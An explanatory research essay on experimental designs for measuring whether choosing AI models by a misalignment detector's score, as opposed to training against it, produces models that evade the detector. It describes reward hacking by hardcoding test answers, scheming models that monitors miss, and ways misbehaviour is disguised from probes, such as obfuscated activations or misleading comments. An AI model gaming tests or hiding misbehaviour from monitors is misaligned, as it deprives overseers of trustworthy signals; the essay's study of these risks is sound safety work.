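# Experimental designs for measuring detector evasion produced by selection alone

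## What does it mean for selection alone to produce evasion?

A misalignment detector is a test that scores an AI model, or the model's outputs, for hidden misbehaviour such as lying to a user or cheating on an exam. Detectors include language models that read another model's writing, probes that measure the numbers inside a model while it works, and audits, which involve questioning a model at length. A developer can train the model against a detector, so that a bad score changes the model itself. Or the developer can keep the scores out of training and use them only to choose which saved copy to keep, which settings to try again, or which model to release. A blog post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, mentions both uses in the phrase "iterating (or even training) against our detectors".

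Training a model against a detector carries a known risk of evasion, in which the model keeps misbehaving but in a form that the detector scores below the alarm threshold. Researchers disagree about whether selecting by the same score carries the same risk, a smaller one or almost none.

### The parts of a training run

Suppose a company trains a language model to write Python functions. Each problem comes with a few visible tests, which the model can read, and training rewards code that passes them. One problem asks for the largest prime factor of a number, with a visible test that 84 should give 7. The model can write a real factoring routine, or it can write two lines that return 7 whenever the input is 84. Programmers call the second option hardcoding, and it passes the test without solving the problem.

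The company therefore keeps hidden tests with different inputs and does not use them in training or selection. Code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is probably hardcoded, though an ordinary bug can produce the same result, so a careful experimenter also reads a sample of the code. The hidden tests are the ground truth in this example because they measure the misbehaviour independently of any detector under study.

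A model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, that training sets. At each step, the training software computes a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is poor. It then computes the gradient of that loss, which lists, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a model with seven billion weights, the gradient contains seven billion numbers at every step, while a detector's score for a finished model is a single number.

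A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during a training run, and one run can yield many. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared nine openly released models using about 20 checkpoints of each, all from the first trillion tokens of training (a token is a word or a piece of one). A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step.

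A data mixture is the set of proportions in which different kinds of text go into training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open language models, gives an example. For a middle stage of training, the developers drew 100 billion tokens from a pool of 2.19 trillion, and two sets of synthetic mathematics problems made up 0.9% and 0.24% of the result. They chose these shares by exploring datasets for particular skills in small feedback loops, then assessing whole candidate mixtures in central tests. *Olmix* (2026) describes a more formal method from the same project, which trains a swarm of models on different mixtures and fits a regression that predicts performance from the proportions. If the regression predicted a detector's score instead, it would pick out mixtures whose models look clean to the detector. Hyperparameters and data mixture together make up most of a training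 recipe. The candidate pool is the set of trained models or recipes from which a developer picks.

That leaves the probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) and scores them for a concept such as deception. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a simple way to build one. Its researchers used models they had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and sound code when it gave 2023. They ran a few labelled texts through the model and stored the activations at the last token in one middle layer. They then subtracted the average for one label from the average for the other to get a direction, and scored each new prompt by its position along that direction. This worked with only two texts, which were the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes".

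The coding company could build its probe the same way, from honest and hardcoded solutions. To score a whole model, it would run the probe on the model's solutions to a few hundred problems and calculate the share that score above the alarm threshold.

### How a score reaches a model

That score can affect what the company ends up with through at least six routes, listed below from the feedback closest to the weights to the feedback furthest from them.

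1. The gradient passes through the detector. The company adds the probe's score to the loss. A linear probe is a differentiable function of the activations, so the training software can work out, for every weight, which small change would lower the score, and the weights move accordingly. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a strong signal on how to break the probe. The score falls if the model stops hardcoding. It also falls with obfuscated activations, where the hardcoding goes on and its internal representation changes so that the probe misses it.

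2. The score enters the reward. In reinforcement learning the model writes several solutions to a problem, each solution earns a number, and the update makes the better-rewarded solutions more likely. The company subtracts the detector's score from the reward for passing tests. One number per solution flows back, with no gradient through the detector, so the model has to hit on a low-scoring kind of hardcoding before training can reinforce it. The weights still change in response to the score. One way to evade here is an obfuscated policy, misbehaviour whose text has changed so that even the original model's activations on that text look clean. A model might, for instance, hardcode the answers under a comment that presents them as a sensible lookup table. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* treats it as an open question how much harder a probe is to break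 without gradients.

3. The score labels preference data. In preference learning the model trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this route with lies in place of hardcoding. They gave a truthful answer a value of 1, a lie that their probe caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2, on the assumption that cheap labellers like a lie they do not recognise. With those values a missed lie beats the truth in about 73% of pairs. The detector plays no part after the labelling, so all that flows back is one bit per lie, caught or missed, which then shapes the weight updates through the labels. Cundy and Gleave point out that simply giving human labellers a probe-based alarm amounts to the same procedure.

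Under selection alone, the detector's score is used only to choose among models produced by ordinary training. No weight update depends on the score, as it would in direct training through a gradient, a reward or a label.

4. The score chooses recipes over repeated rounds. The company trains ten models on ten recipes, scores them, varies the recipes that did best and trains again. A handful of numbers per round flows back to the people, or the search program, that write the next recipes. The recipes change, and no weight update uses the score. The company may also resume training from the best-scoring checkpoint, and then the weights themselves, with whatever habits they encode, pass into the next round.

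5. The score chooses a checkpoint once. The company trains as usual, saves 20 checkpoints, scores them all at the end and keeps the one with the lowest score. This is one-shot selection, because the whole pool existed before anybody ran the detector. The only thing the score changes is which file the company keeps.

6. The score approves or rejects a release. A single pass or fail comes back, and the model stays as it was. Much depends on what follows a rejection. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines a developer who throws the failed model away and draws another idea at random from a fixed list, so that the failure has no influence on which idea comes next. The post concedes that ordinary validation in machine learning works differently: developers let earlier scores guide what they try next, and they usually push the score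 as high as it will go instead of stopping at a threshold. A release gate used in that way is repeated selection under another name.

Some practices are hard to classify as selection or direct training. If the company discards the solutions that its detector flags and trains the model on the rest, that is direct training, even though it looks like selection, because the score determines what the weights learn from. If the company compares two data mixtures by the detector scores of the models they produced, that is selection. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post on validation, objects to any sharp division between training measures and validation measures, since an ordinary training objective already contains many quantities that correlate with good behaviour. The objection is a good reason to question how independent a detector is of earlier training,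 but it doesn't affect the definition, which depends only on whether a weight update uses the score.

### What a clean score can mean

Suppose the company has selected a model, and the detector flags few of its solutions. The model may have stopped hardcoding, or it may still hardcode in a form that scores below the threshold. The detector may have degraded, meaning it can no longer tell hardcoded code from honest code at any threshold. Or the score may be low by chance. To tell these explanations apart, the company needs standard measures of detector quality.

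The false negative rate is the share of hardcoded solutions that the detector fails to flag, and the false positive rate is the share of honest solutions that it flags. Both rates depend on the detector's threshold. When Cundy and Gleave raised the permitted false positive rate of their probe from 0 to 25%, the share of lies it caught rose from about 35% to 99.8%. They expect developers to accept more missed lies to keep false alarms low, because each false alarm has to be reviewed.

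AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hardcoded solution scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Anthropic's two-text probe reached 0.993. The other common measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between the mean scores on bad and good behaviour, in standard deviations.

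When both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, one measure fixes the other:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If we pick one hardcoded and one honest solution at random and subtract the honest score from the hardcoded one, the difference has mean d′ and variance 1 + 1 = 2, and AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive. *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* (Irwin and Hautus, 2015) works through a case in which d′ = 0.752 gives an AUROC of 0.702. If the scores on bad behaviour have a different standard deviation σ, the denominator becomes √(1 + σ²). *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* (Selker, van den Bergh and colleagues, 2019) uses this general form for memory tests.

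A hypothetical example shows why the company needs more than one of these numbers. Suppose the detector's scores have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 on honest solutions and 2 on hardcoded ones. The alarm threshold is 1.645, which 5% of honest solutions exceed. With the threshold fixed, the scores can shift in three ways.

| Case | Mean, honest | Mean, hardcoded | d′ | AUROC | Hardcoded solutions missed | Honest solutions flagged |
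|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 36% | 5% |
| All scores fall | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 | 74% | 0.4% |
| Only hardcoded scores fall | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 74% | 5% |
| Only honest scores rise | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.76 | 36% | 26% |

When all scores fall together, the detector misses twice as much hardcoding as before but still separates the two classes equally well, so this is evasion without degradation. The company can restore the original error rates by lowering the threshold to 0.645. Selker and colleagues explain that changing the threshold changes the hit and false-alarm rates but not d′. But the company needs ground truth to know that the scores have shifted.

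When only the scores of hardcoded solutions fall, the detector misses the same 74%, but changing the threshold can't restore its earlier performance, so evasion and degradation have happened together. When honest solutions start to look suspicious, the detector has degraded but misses no more hardcoding than before, and its operators mainly notice many more false alarms. Degradation can also happen without any pressure from the detector. Representation drift, a side effect of training that changes how the model represents a concept, can make a probe less accurate even if nobody trained or selected against it.

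Luck affects the scores because the company scores a limited number of solutions. If a detector flags 29% of a model's solutions in the long run, the rate measured on a sample of 200 will have a standard error of about three percentage points. Twenty checkpoints that hardcode equally often will therefore get different scores, and selection keeps the one with the lowest. In a related case from Anthropic's probe work, researchers tried 1,000 random directions as probes. Most did poorly, but the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Chance does not explain all of that result, because the models represented their coming misbehaviour so strongly that many methods could have detected it. Still, reporting only the best direction would greatly overstate how well a typical random direction works.

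Good behaviour and evasion can lower a detector's flag rate by the same amount. Suppose a starting model hardcodes 40% of its solutions. The original detector in the table flags about 29% of all its solutions, and another 14% are hardcoded but not flagged. The company wants a lower flag rate and ends up with one of two models. Model A hardcodes only 10% of the time, and the detector scores its hardcoded and honest solutions as before. Model B still hardcodes 40% of the time, but the detector's scores for all its solutions have fallen by one standard deviation. The detector flags about 11% of the solutions from either model, but undetected hardcoding makes up roughly 4% of model A's output and 30% of model B's.

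Direct training and selection can both reduce the flagged share from 29% to 11%. It is an open question whether, for the same improvement in detector score, selection tends to leave as much undetected misbehaviour as direct training.

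## Can choosing among finished models cause evasion at all?

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued, in the post on validation mentioned earlier, that selecting models by a detector's score is different in kind from training against the detector. He was responding to the view that a developer who detects misalignment can only pause AI development, which he thinks implausible, or train against the detector, which he thinks doomed. He proposes a third option, which is to discard a model that fails and try another training idea.

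### One thousand models and one test

MacDermott calls a model aligned if it does what its developers intend and misaligned if it does not. In the coding company's case, an aligned model would write real solutions and a misaligned one would hardcode. His imaginary developer has a list of training ideas, and an idea drawn at random produces an aligned model 10% of the time. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But the test is easy to circumvent, because for every misaligned model that fails it, there is another with only slightly different weights that is also misaligned and passes.

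If the training loss penalises failing the test, MacDermott expects about 10% of models that pass to be aligned, the same share as without the test. A training run heading for a detectably misaligned model needs only a small adjustment to produce a similar model whose misalignment the test misses, so the penalty mostly hides misalignment. This is his judgement, since nobody can calculate exactly how changing the loss redirects a training run.

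If a developer draws new models until one passes the test, the chance that the chosen model is aligned can be calculated exactly. For example, if 100 out of 1,000 models are aligned, the test might pass 90 of them. If it also misses one in ten of the 900 misaligned models, it passes 90 of those too. The developer ends up with a random one of these 180 models, which has a 50% chance of being aligned.

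| Procedure | Final model aligned | Misaligned and caught | Misaligned and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train one model, then test it | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| Draw new models until one passes | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Train against the test (MacDermott's estimate) | 10% | 0% | 90% |

An evader here is a misaligned model that passes the test. One-shot selection creates no evaders, since the pool holds the same 90, with the same weights, before and after the test. But selection raises their share of the misaligned models from 10% before selection to 100% after it. A developer who trains a single model gets an evader 9% of the time, while one who accepts only a model that passes gets an evader 50% of the time.

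After either selection or direct training, the misaligned models a developer releases all pass the test, so it is hard to tell from those models alone which process was responsible. Finding out whether the evaders were there from the start requires examining the rejected models too.

MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds". The first person who manages it probably does speak French. Bob uses the same test, but he announces the prize and the phrase on a poster, so his candidates can adapt to it. The first passer-by looks up the translation whether or not they know any French.

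The 50% depends heavily on the two starting numbers, and MacDermott also gives a weaker case. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. He adds that a few decent detectors could together match one very good one if their errors were independent. In the weaker case, it would take seven such detectors, each doubling the odds, to raise the chance of alignment above 50%.

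A post on the forum LessWrong describes the same trade-off in general terms, for a developer deciding whether to train against a monitor for scheming, which is a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. It divides the models that training might produce into aligned models, weak schemers that the monitor catches and strong schemers that it misses. If these make up 30%, 60% and 10% of the models, and training removes the weak schemers but changes nothing else, the aligned share rises from 30% to 75% and the strong schemers' share from 10% to 25%.

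Training may do more than remove weak schemers, however. The framework measures the extra effect with a coefficient R, the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers after training divided by the same ratio before. The chance of a strong schemer stays level or falls only if

R ≥ 1 + (share of weak schemers ÷ share of aligned models)

With the shares above, R has to reach 3. The more often the monitor catches models across different checkpoints, the higher R must be, because more of them could turn into strong schemers. Discarding every model the monitor catches and starting again gives R = 1 if the runs are independent. MacDermott's estimate for training against the test gives an R of about 1/9 if we count only the aligned models that pass, because their ratio to evaders goes from 90 to 90 at the start to 100 to 900 at the end.

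### Related tries

Treating training ideas as independent is a large assumption. A reader of MacDermott's post pointed out that they probably succeed or fail together, because alignment may be easy, in which case many ideas work, or hard, in which case almost none do. MacDermott's developer instead draws from a list that mixes good and bad ideas.

In an extreme version, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does, and the test is the same as before. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as in the original calculation. If the first fails and the second passes, the second has a 10% chance of being aligned, because a failure is much more likely if none of the ideas work. If the third model is the first to pass, the chance is about 1%. A developer who continues until a model passes will always get a pass eventually, whether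 or not the ideas work, and will have an aligned model 10% of the time.

MacDermott expects this figure from training against the test, but here selection alone produces it, using a test whose error rates never change. Testing still helps wherever some ideas work and others do not, as the reply to the reader's objection pointed out, but candidate pools at real companies are likely to contain closely related models. Runs that differ in a few hyperparameters can look almost identical from outside, and 20 checkpoints from one run share most of their history. A report that a model passed therefore means little unless it includes the number of related models that failed before it.

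### When training on the test gives the better model

The reply to MacDermott mentioned earlier, which objected to a sharp division between training and validation measures, also disputes his conclusion. Its author writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after passing = (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass) × odds of alignment before the test

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how informative a pass is. This ratio and the starting odds both depend on how the developer trained the models. With resampling in MacDermott's example, the likelihood ratio is 90/10 = 9 and the starting odds are 1 to 9, so the odds after a pass are even. If training against the test makes every model pass, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9.

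According to the reply, there is no reason for MacDermott's estimate to hold the starting odds fixed. If training on the test makes every model pass but also makes 60% of them aligned, the test becomes worthless, yet the developer still does better than with resampling, which gives 50%. Training beats resampling in this example only if it raises the aligned share above 50%, but with a weaker test a much smaller increase would be enough.

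The author sketches how training might do that. The developer trains a weak model, asks it "are you aligned?", and starts again until the answer is yes. The model then goes through a curriculum that makes it more capable, designed so that honest models learn easily and dishonest ones with difficulty, while training penalises any answer of no. By the end the model could easily lie about its alignment, so its answer is no longer evidence. But if values form early and then persist, the early pressure may have made the model aligned before it could fake the answer. The example depends heavily on the curriculum, and the author does not show how to build one. It does show that training can improve a model's alignment even while making the test of that alignment useless.

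The same author questions MacDermott's inference that evasion is easy because detectable models have undetectable near neighbours. Training also responds to everything else in the loss. A penalty of 1 unit for failing the test would change little if the original loss were 10 units lower for the detectable misaligned model than for its undetectable neighbour, but it could move training towards the neighbour if the original loss were nearly equal for the two. So the distance between two models in weights does not by itself determine which one training will reach.

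Selection can also do harm by itself when the test is bad enough. One of the reply's examples is a test that rewards admitting very few mistakes. A mostly aligned model may admit its small mistakes and fail, while a misaligned one admits none and passes. If 40% of aligned models and 80% of misaligned models pass, drawing until one passes lowers the chance that the chosen model is aligned from 10% to about 5%, so the developer would do better to take the first model without testing it.

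Cost also affects the comparison. In MacDermott's example 18% of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six full training runs on average. In the reply's scenario, each run costs $10 billion and the organisation is willing to discard only a few. With a budget of three runs, the developer has a 55% chance of ending with no model that passes. The developer would then be under strong pressure to change the recipe in response to the failures. The reply recommends doing so, arguing that a developer with a good test and many tries should use the failures to identify and drop bad training ideas.

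### Learning from earlier scores

When the coding company drops the ideas that score badly, it selects repeatedly instead of once, and the calculation for 1,000 models no longer applies. Suppose that for most of the company's recipes, 18% of models pass, as in MacDermott's example, but for one recipe, 81% pass. The company would naturally use that recipe for its next round of training.

Two different recipes could produce this result. One makes aligned models 10% of the time, like the others, but its misaligned models hide hardcoded answers so well that 80% of them pass the detector. Only 11% of the models that pass are aligned. The other recipe makes aligned models 89% of the time, and the detector catches its misaligned models as often as before, so 99% of the models that pass are aligned. The detector passes the same share of models from both recipes, so the company cannot tell from the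 scores which one it has found.

The first recipe brings the company almost to the 10% that MacDermott expects from direct training, even though no weight update has used the detector's score. Repeated selection finds better models if the recipes differ mainly in how often they produce misbehaviour, and evaders if they differ mainly in how visible the misbehaviour is. As Redwood Research notes, iterating against a detector is more useful the more robust the detector is, and a detector that few recipes can fool makes the second case more likely.

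In one-shot selection, the company can only pick an evader that already exists, but evasion can build up over several rounds if each round resumes from the best-scoring checkpoint. A small change that makes hardcoding slightly less visible can survive one round, and a further change can build on it in the next. The model can then come to evade the detector in a way that would have been very unlikely to appear in a single run.

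Even without further rounds, stopping at a threshold differs from taking the best score. MacDermott's developer accepts any model that passes. If one of the 90 evaders has the cleanest score of all 1,000 models, that developer has a 1 in 180 chance of picking it, while a developer who takes the top-scoring model always picks it. How often the top model is an evader depends on the extreme scores in the pool, which can't be inferred from the two pass rates.

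MacDermott accepts that ordinary validation differs from his example in these ways, but he still thinks much of it is trying things at random until something scores well. In his view, this plausibly puts it most of the way from gradient-based training to pure resampling. He also points out that machine learning researchers can overfit to a validation set, but that in practice this causes far less trouble than overfitting to training data. That experience comes from tasks such as image classification, so it is reassuring about detectors only if evasive models are about as hard to find by chance as image classifiers that do well on the validation set by accident.

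Some of this disagreement is older than his post. In *Circumventing interpretability* (2022), Lee Sharkey, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, catalogued ways an AI might hide its thinking from tools that read its internals. He suggested that developers use such tools to decide whether to keep a model, but leave them out of the training loss. He called this a mulligan, after the free second shot in golf. He argued that the looser feedback loop would make the tools harder to Goodhart, meaning it would be harder to improve the measure without improving what it stands for. He also expected project leaders to resist throwing away a model that had taken weeks and millions of dollars to train.

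A commenter agreed that selection applies much weaker pressure but doubted that this would solve the problem in the long run. If the filter already covers everything the developers know how to look for, and they gain no new insight as they retrain, enough rounds of rejection could produce the same kind of evasion as training against the tool. The commenter thought developers would probably gain insight or time, and claimed only that a model that passes a filter after many rounds is not guaranteed to be safer than one trained on it. Sharkey agreed.

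Beren Millidge, quoted in the post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, considers the problem of repeated tries manageable. He compares it to multiple comparisons in statistics, where running enough tests will produce a significant result by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Under MacDermott's numbers, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 misaligned models passes. If the developer tightens the threshold until each misaligned model passes only 0.5% of the time, that chance falls to about 10%, but more aligned models will fail too.

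This protects against luck as long as the detector's error rate on misaligned models stays at the level the developer measured. It does not protect against the first of the two recipes above, whose misaligned models pass 80% of the time. More broadly, Millidge proposes that developers give more scrutiny to models that have been through more rounds of fine-tuning, and keep some data or interpretability tools that they never train against. If one of these raises an alarm, they would abort the whole process.

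### A test that nobody has used

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, makes a similar demand in a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. He sees no strong principled reason to allow training on a model's behaviour but forbid it on the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before it answers. But he wants developers to keep at least one test and never train on it or anything remotely similar, because only then can they make a decent case that the model has not learned to fool it. He would ideally have several such tests, and he regards the chain of thought as the best candidate.

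His comment is about training, but the example of 1,000 models shows why selection also needs a further test. All 180 survivors passed the first test, so running it again would not help identify the evaders among them. A second test with the same error rates and independent mistakes would pass 81 of the 90 aligned survivors and only 9 of the 90 evaders, raising the aligned share from 50% to 90%. If the second test misses the same evaders as the first, it passes all 90 and adds nothing. A held-out detector is therefore more useful the more its mistakes differ from those of the first test, and it stops being an independent check once a developer starts choosing models by its score.

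As the post's author answered, holding a test back has a drawback, because it may be hard to get aligned reasoning in high-stakes use if training never includes anything close to it. Another commenter replied that developers need a held-out measure to tell whether training has produced good behaviour or hidden misbehaviour. The author thought the analogy with ordinary machine learning was too strict, since parents don't usually avoid teaching a child good behaviour just to keep some situations as a test. But the parenting analogy doesn't help much with measurement, because parents who taught for every situation would also have trouble knowing whether the child had learned more than the examples.

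Developers can also accidentally compromise a held-out test. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* concerns the chain of thought, the signal that Kokotajlo would reserve, and warns that there are many ways for developers to accidentally put optimisation pressure on properties they intended to hold out.

### What an experiment would find

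*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists whether a detector is used for validation or for training as one thing future experiments could vary. The coding company could run such an experiment, using its hidden tests as ground truth. It would apply one-shot selection, repeated selection and direct training to similar starting models, then compare the results at equal detector scores.

MacDermott's argument gives a numerical prediction for one-shot selection. The company can measure how often aligned and misaligned models in the pool pass, then use Bayes' rule to predict the share of survivors that hardcode. If far more survivors hardcoded than predicted, either the tries would have been related or the top scores misleading, since selection cannot have changed the models. He would expect direct training to leave hardcoding near its original rate while the alarms disappear, and repeated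 selection to give results closer to one-shot selection than to direct training.

The view that Sharkey and the commenter shared suggests varying the number of selection rounds. Under repeated selection, the detector's miss rate should start near the one-shot result, and it may climb towards the rate under direct training if the developers add no new insight. A miss rate that stayed level over many rounds, with a detector that direct training easily defeats, would support MacDermott's position.

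Under the reply's odds formula, the ranking of the three methods can vary. A method can improve the share of models that hardcode while worsening the likelihood ratio of a pass, or the reverse, so the experimenters would have to report both for each method. According to the reply, direct training should do best when it starts early, on a model too weak to fool the detector. If direct training did worst with every detector and at every starting point, the reply's main claim would lose much of its practical interest.

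The LessWrong framework would express the same results as a value of R for each method, close to 1 for one-shot selection from independent runs. It suggests estimating R by training against some monitors and evaluating with others that seem uncorrelated with them, but cautions that the estimate may not hold in situations nobody measured. Kokotajlo's requirement rests on a similar hope that a detector kept out of training will still flag hardcoding after the detector used in training has stopped flagging it. He makes no prediction about selection. If the held-out detector also stopped flagging hardcoding while the hidden tests still exposed it, the evasion would have spread beyond the detector that caused it, and a developer without hidden tests would have no warning.

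## How much pressure does selection apply?

A developer who trains 100 models and keeps the one with the cleanest detector score passes very little information from the detector to the final model. Choosing one of n models conveys at most log₂ n bits, or 6.6 bits for 100 models. A gradient, by comparison, supplies a number for every weight at every step.

### Picking the best of n

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much selection changes which model the developer is likely to end up with. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made a model, averaged over the models selection picks. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

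To calculate it, give each model a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of ordinary models with worse scores. A model drawn at random is equally likely to have any rank. For the winner to have rank u, the other n − 1 models must all fall below it, which makes that rank n·uⁿ⁻¹ times likelier than before. Among winners, log u averages −1/n, so

divergence = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

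| Independent models in the pool | Information, at most | Divergence, at most | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 1.40 nats | 1.54 |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 3.62 nats | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 5.91 nats | 3.24 |

The last column assumes normally distributed scores, with the detector's score reversed so that higher means cleaner. Each tenfold increase in training compute produces a smaller improvement than the last.

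Several papers had used this formula as the exact divergence for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a scorer picks one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, for which the divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), however large n becomes. The same mathematics applies to selecting among trained models if each is an independent draw from the same source.

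A pass/fail detector limits selection in a similar way. In MacDermott's example, 18% of models pass, so drawing until one passes makes each passing model 1/0.18 ≈ 5.6 times more likely to be chosen. The divergence is 1.71 nats, about the same as when choosing the top scorer among 14 models.

The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is never larger than n, so picking the best of 100 runs raises the chance of choosing any kind of model by at most a factor of 100. If one run in 100,000 produces a model that hardcodes invisibly, one-shot selection from 100 runs will pick one at most once in 1,000 attempts. Direct training has no such limit, because each update can make the next form of evasion likelier. The mathematics therefore supports MacDermott's view when evaders are rare, but in his own example they make up 9% of the pool, and a factor of 5.6 is enough to bring them to 50%.

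### What a high score consists of

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose half of the variance in the coding company's clean scores comes from how rarely its models hardcode answers. Another 20% comes from traits that fool the detector, such as a habit of writing plausible comments above hardcoded answers, and the remaining 30% is measurement noise. The three components are independent and normally distributed.

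When a model's score is unusually high, each part of the score contributes to the excess, on average, in proportion to its variance. The best of 100 models scores 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, of which 1.25 come from good behaviour, 0.50 from traits that fool the detector and 0.75 from noise. If the company scores the winner again on fresh problems, the expected score drops to 1.76, because the noise part averages out to zero while the other two parts are real properties of the model and remain.

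Under these assumptions, the gains from good behaviour and from fooling the detector stay in a ratio of 5 to 2, whether the pool holds ten models or a million. This result depends heavily on the two traits being independent. Gupta (2026), in *Center-of-Mass Interpretation of Evolution Strategies*, cites an equation George Price published in 1970, in which selection changes a trait's average by the trait's covariance with fitness, which for the company is the clean score. If the models that hardcode most also hide it best, the two traits might have a covariance of −0.25, with a variance of 0.2 for good behaviour and 0.5 for fooling traits. The covariance of good behaviour with the score would then be 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, and selection would make hardcoding slightly more common.

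The example also assumes 100 separate training runs. Suppose the company instead scores 20 checkpoints from one run, which share so much history that only 10% of the original variance in good behaviour and in fooling traits remains among them. The standard deviation of each trait is then √0.1, or about 32%, of its original value. If the scores had no noise, picking the best of these 20 checkpoints would shift these traits about as much as picking the better of two independent runs.

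Noise doesn't shrink in the same way, since the company measures each checkpoint afresh.

| Candidate pool | Gain from good behaviour | Gain from fooling traits | Gain from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent runs | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 20 independent runs | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 20 checkpoints of one run | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

Choosing among neighbouring checkpoints therefore mostly selects for favourable measurement noise. Some pairs of real checkpoints are more alike than others, and an early one may differ a lot from a late one, so experimenters have to estimate the effective number of draws for each run.

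### When the top score is an error

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains four mechanisms behind it, which Manheim and Garrabrant had distinguished. The regressional kind arises whenever the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. The noise and the fooling traits in the company's example are regressional. In the extremal kind, optimisation reaches scores so unusual that the measure and the goal are no longer related as they were before.

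The causal kind arises when a feature accompanies the goal without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. The coding company could make this mistake under repeated selection if it noticed that well-commented code scores clean and changed its recipes to produce more comments. In the adversarial kind, the model manipulates the measure. The paper did not cover this, on the grounds that the models it studied were too weak to try.

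The harm one-shot selection can do depends largely on how common extreme errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat a measure as the goal plus an error and study the effect of stricter selection. If the errors are normally distributed, the measure becomes less informative among the top candidates, but only slowly, and the goal keeps improving. In the company's example, the correlation between clean score and good behaviour is 0.71 over the whole pool and about 0.30 within the top 1%.

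A power-law error produces extreme values far more often. If the goal is bounded, stricter selection then improves it at first but eventually returns it to the level of a random pick. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for such errors is that a correlation of 0.99 justifies selecting the top 14% and nothing stricter. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

They also simulated a recommendation system, drawing 100,000 settings at random and scoring each with a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. The measure had a 0.8 correlation with the goal, user satisfaction. The top-scoring setting reached 61,099 on the measure but only 986 on the goal, while the best setting in the pool would have reached 56,539 on the goal. The whole loss came from a single choice from a fixed pool, with no training against the measure.

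Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a related result for a developer who accepts anything whose score, the sum of true quality and error, exceeds a threshold. If errors are independent of quality and sufficiently light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold raises average quality without limit. If the errors have a heavy enough tail, average quality returns to its level without selection as the threshold rises, because very high scores nearly always come from large errors. They tested two reward models, which score text by predicting human preferences, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring. But they think real errors probably depend on quality, and they measured scores across texts, whereas a developer choosing among trained models needs to know how heavy the tails are across models.

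El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the error depends on the goal, with its heaviest tail where the goal is worst, stricter selection can push the goal down without limit. Detector errors may well follow this pattern, since an honest model has no hardcoding for the detector to miss.

Suppose that one run in 200 happens to produce a model whose hardcoding the probe misses entirely, and that this raises the model's clean score by five standard deviations. The chance that a pool contains at least one such model is 5% for a pool of ten, 39% for a pool of 100, and nearly 100% for a pool of 1,000. If the pool contains one, the company will usually select it. A larger pool therefore gives the company a model with a cleaner score but a higher chance of being an evader.

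### Reusing the detector

Repeated selection has a statistical counterpart in the repeated use of a holdout set, which is data that analysts keep out of training and use to check their results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied this reuse in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. An analyst who tests a fixed list of hypotheses can correct for the length of the list, as Millidge suggests, but that correction no longer applies when the analyst uses earlier results to choose the next test. The paper gives hyperparameter tuning as a prominent example.

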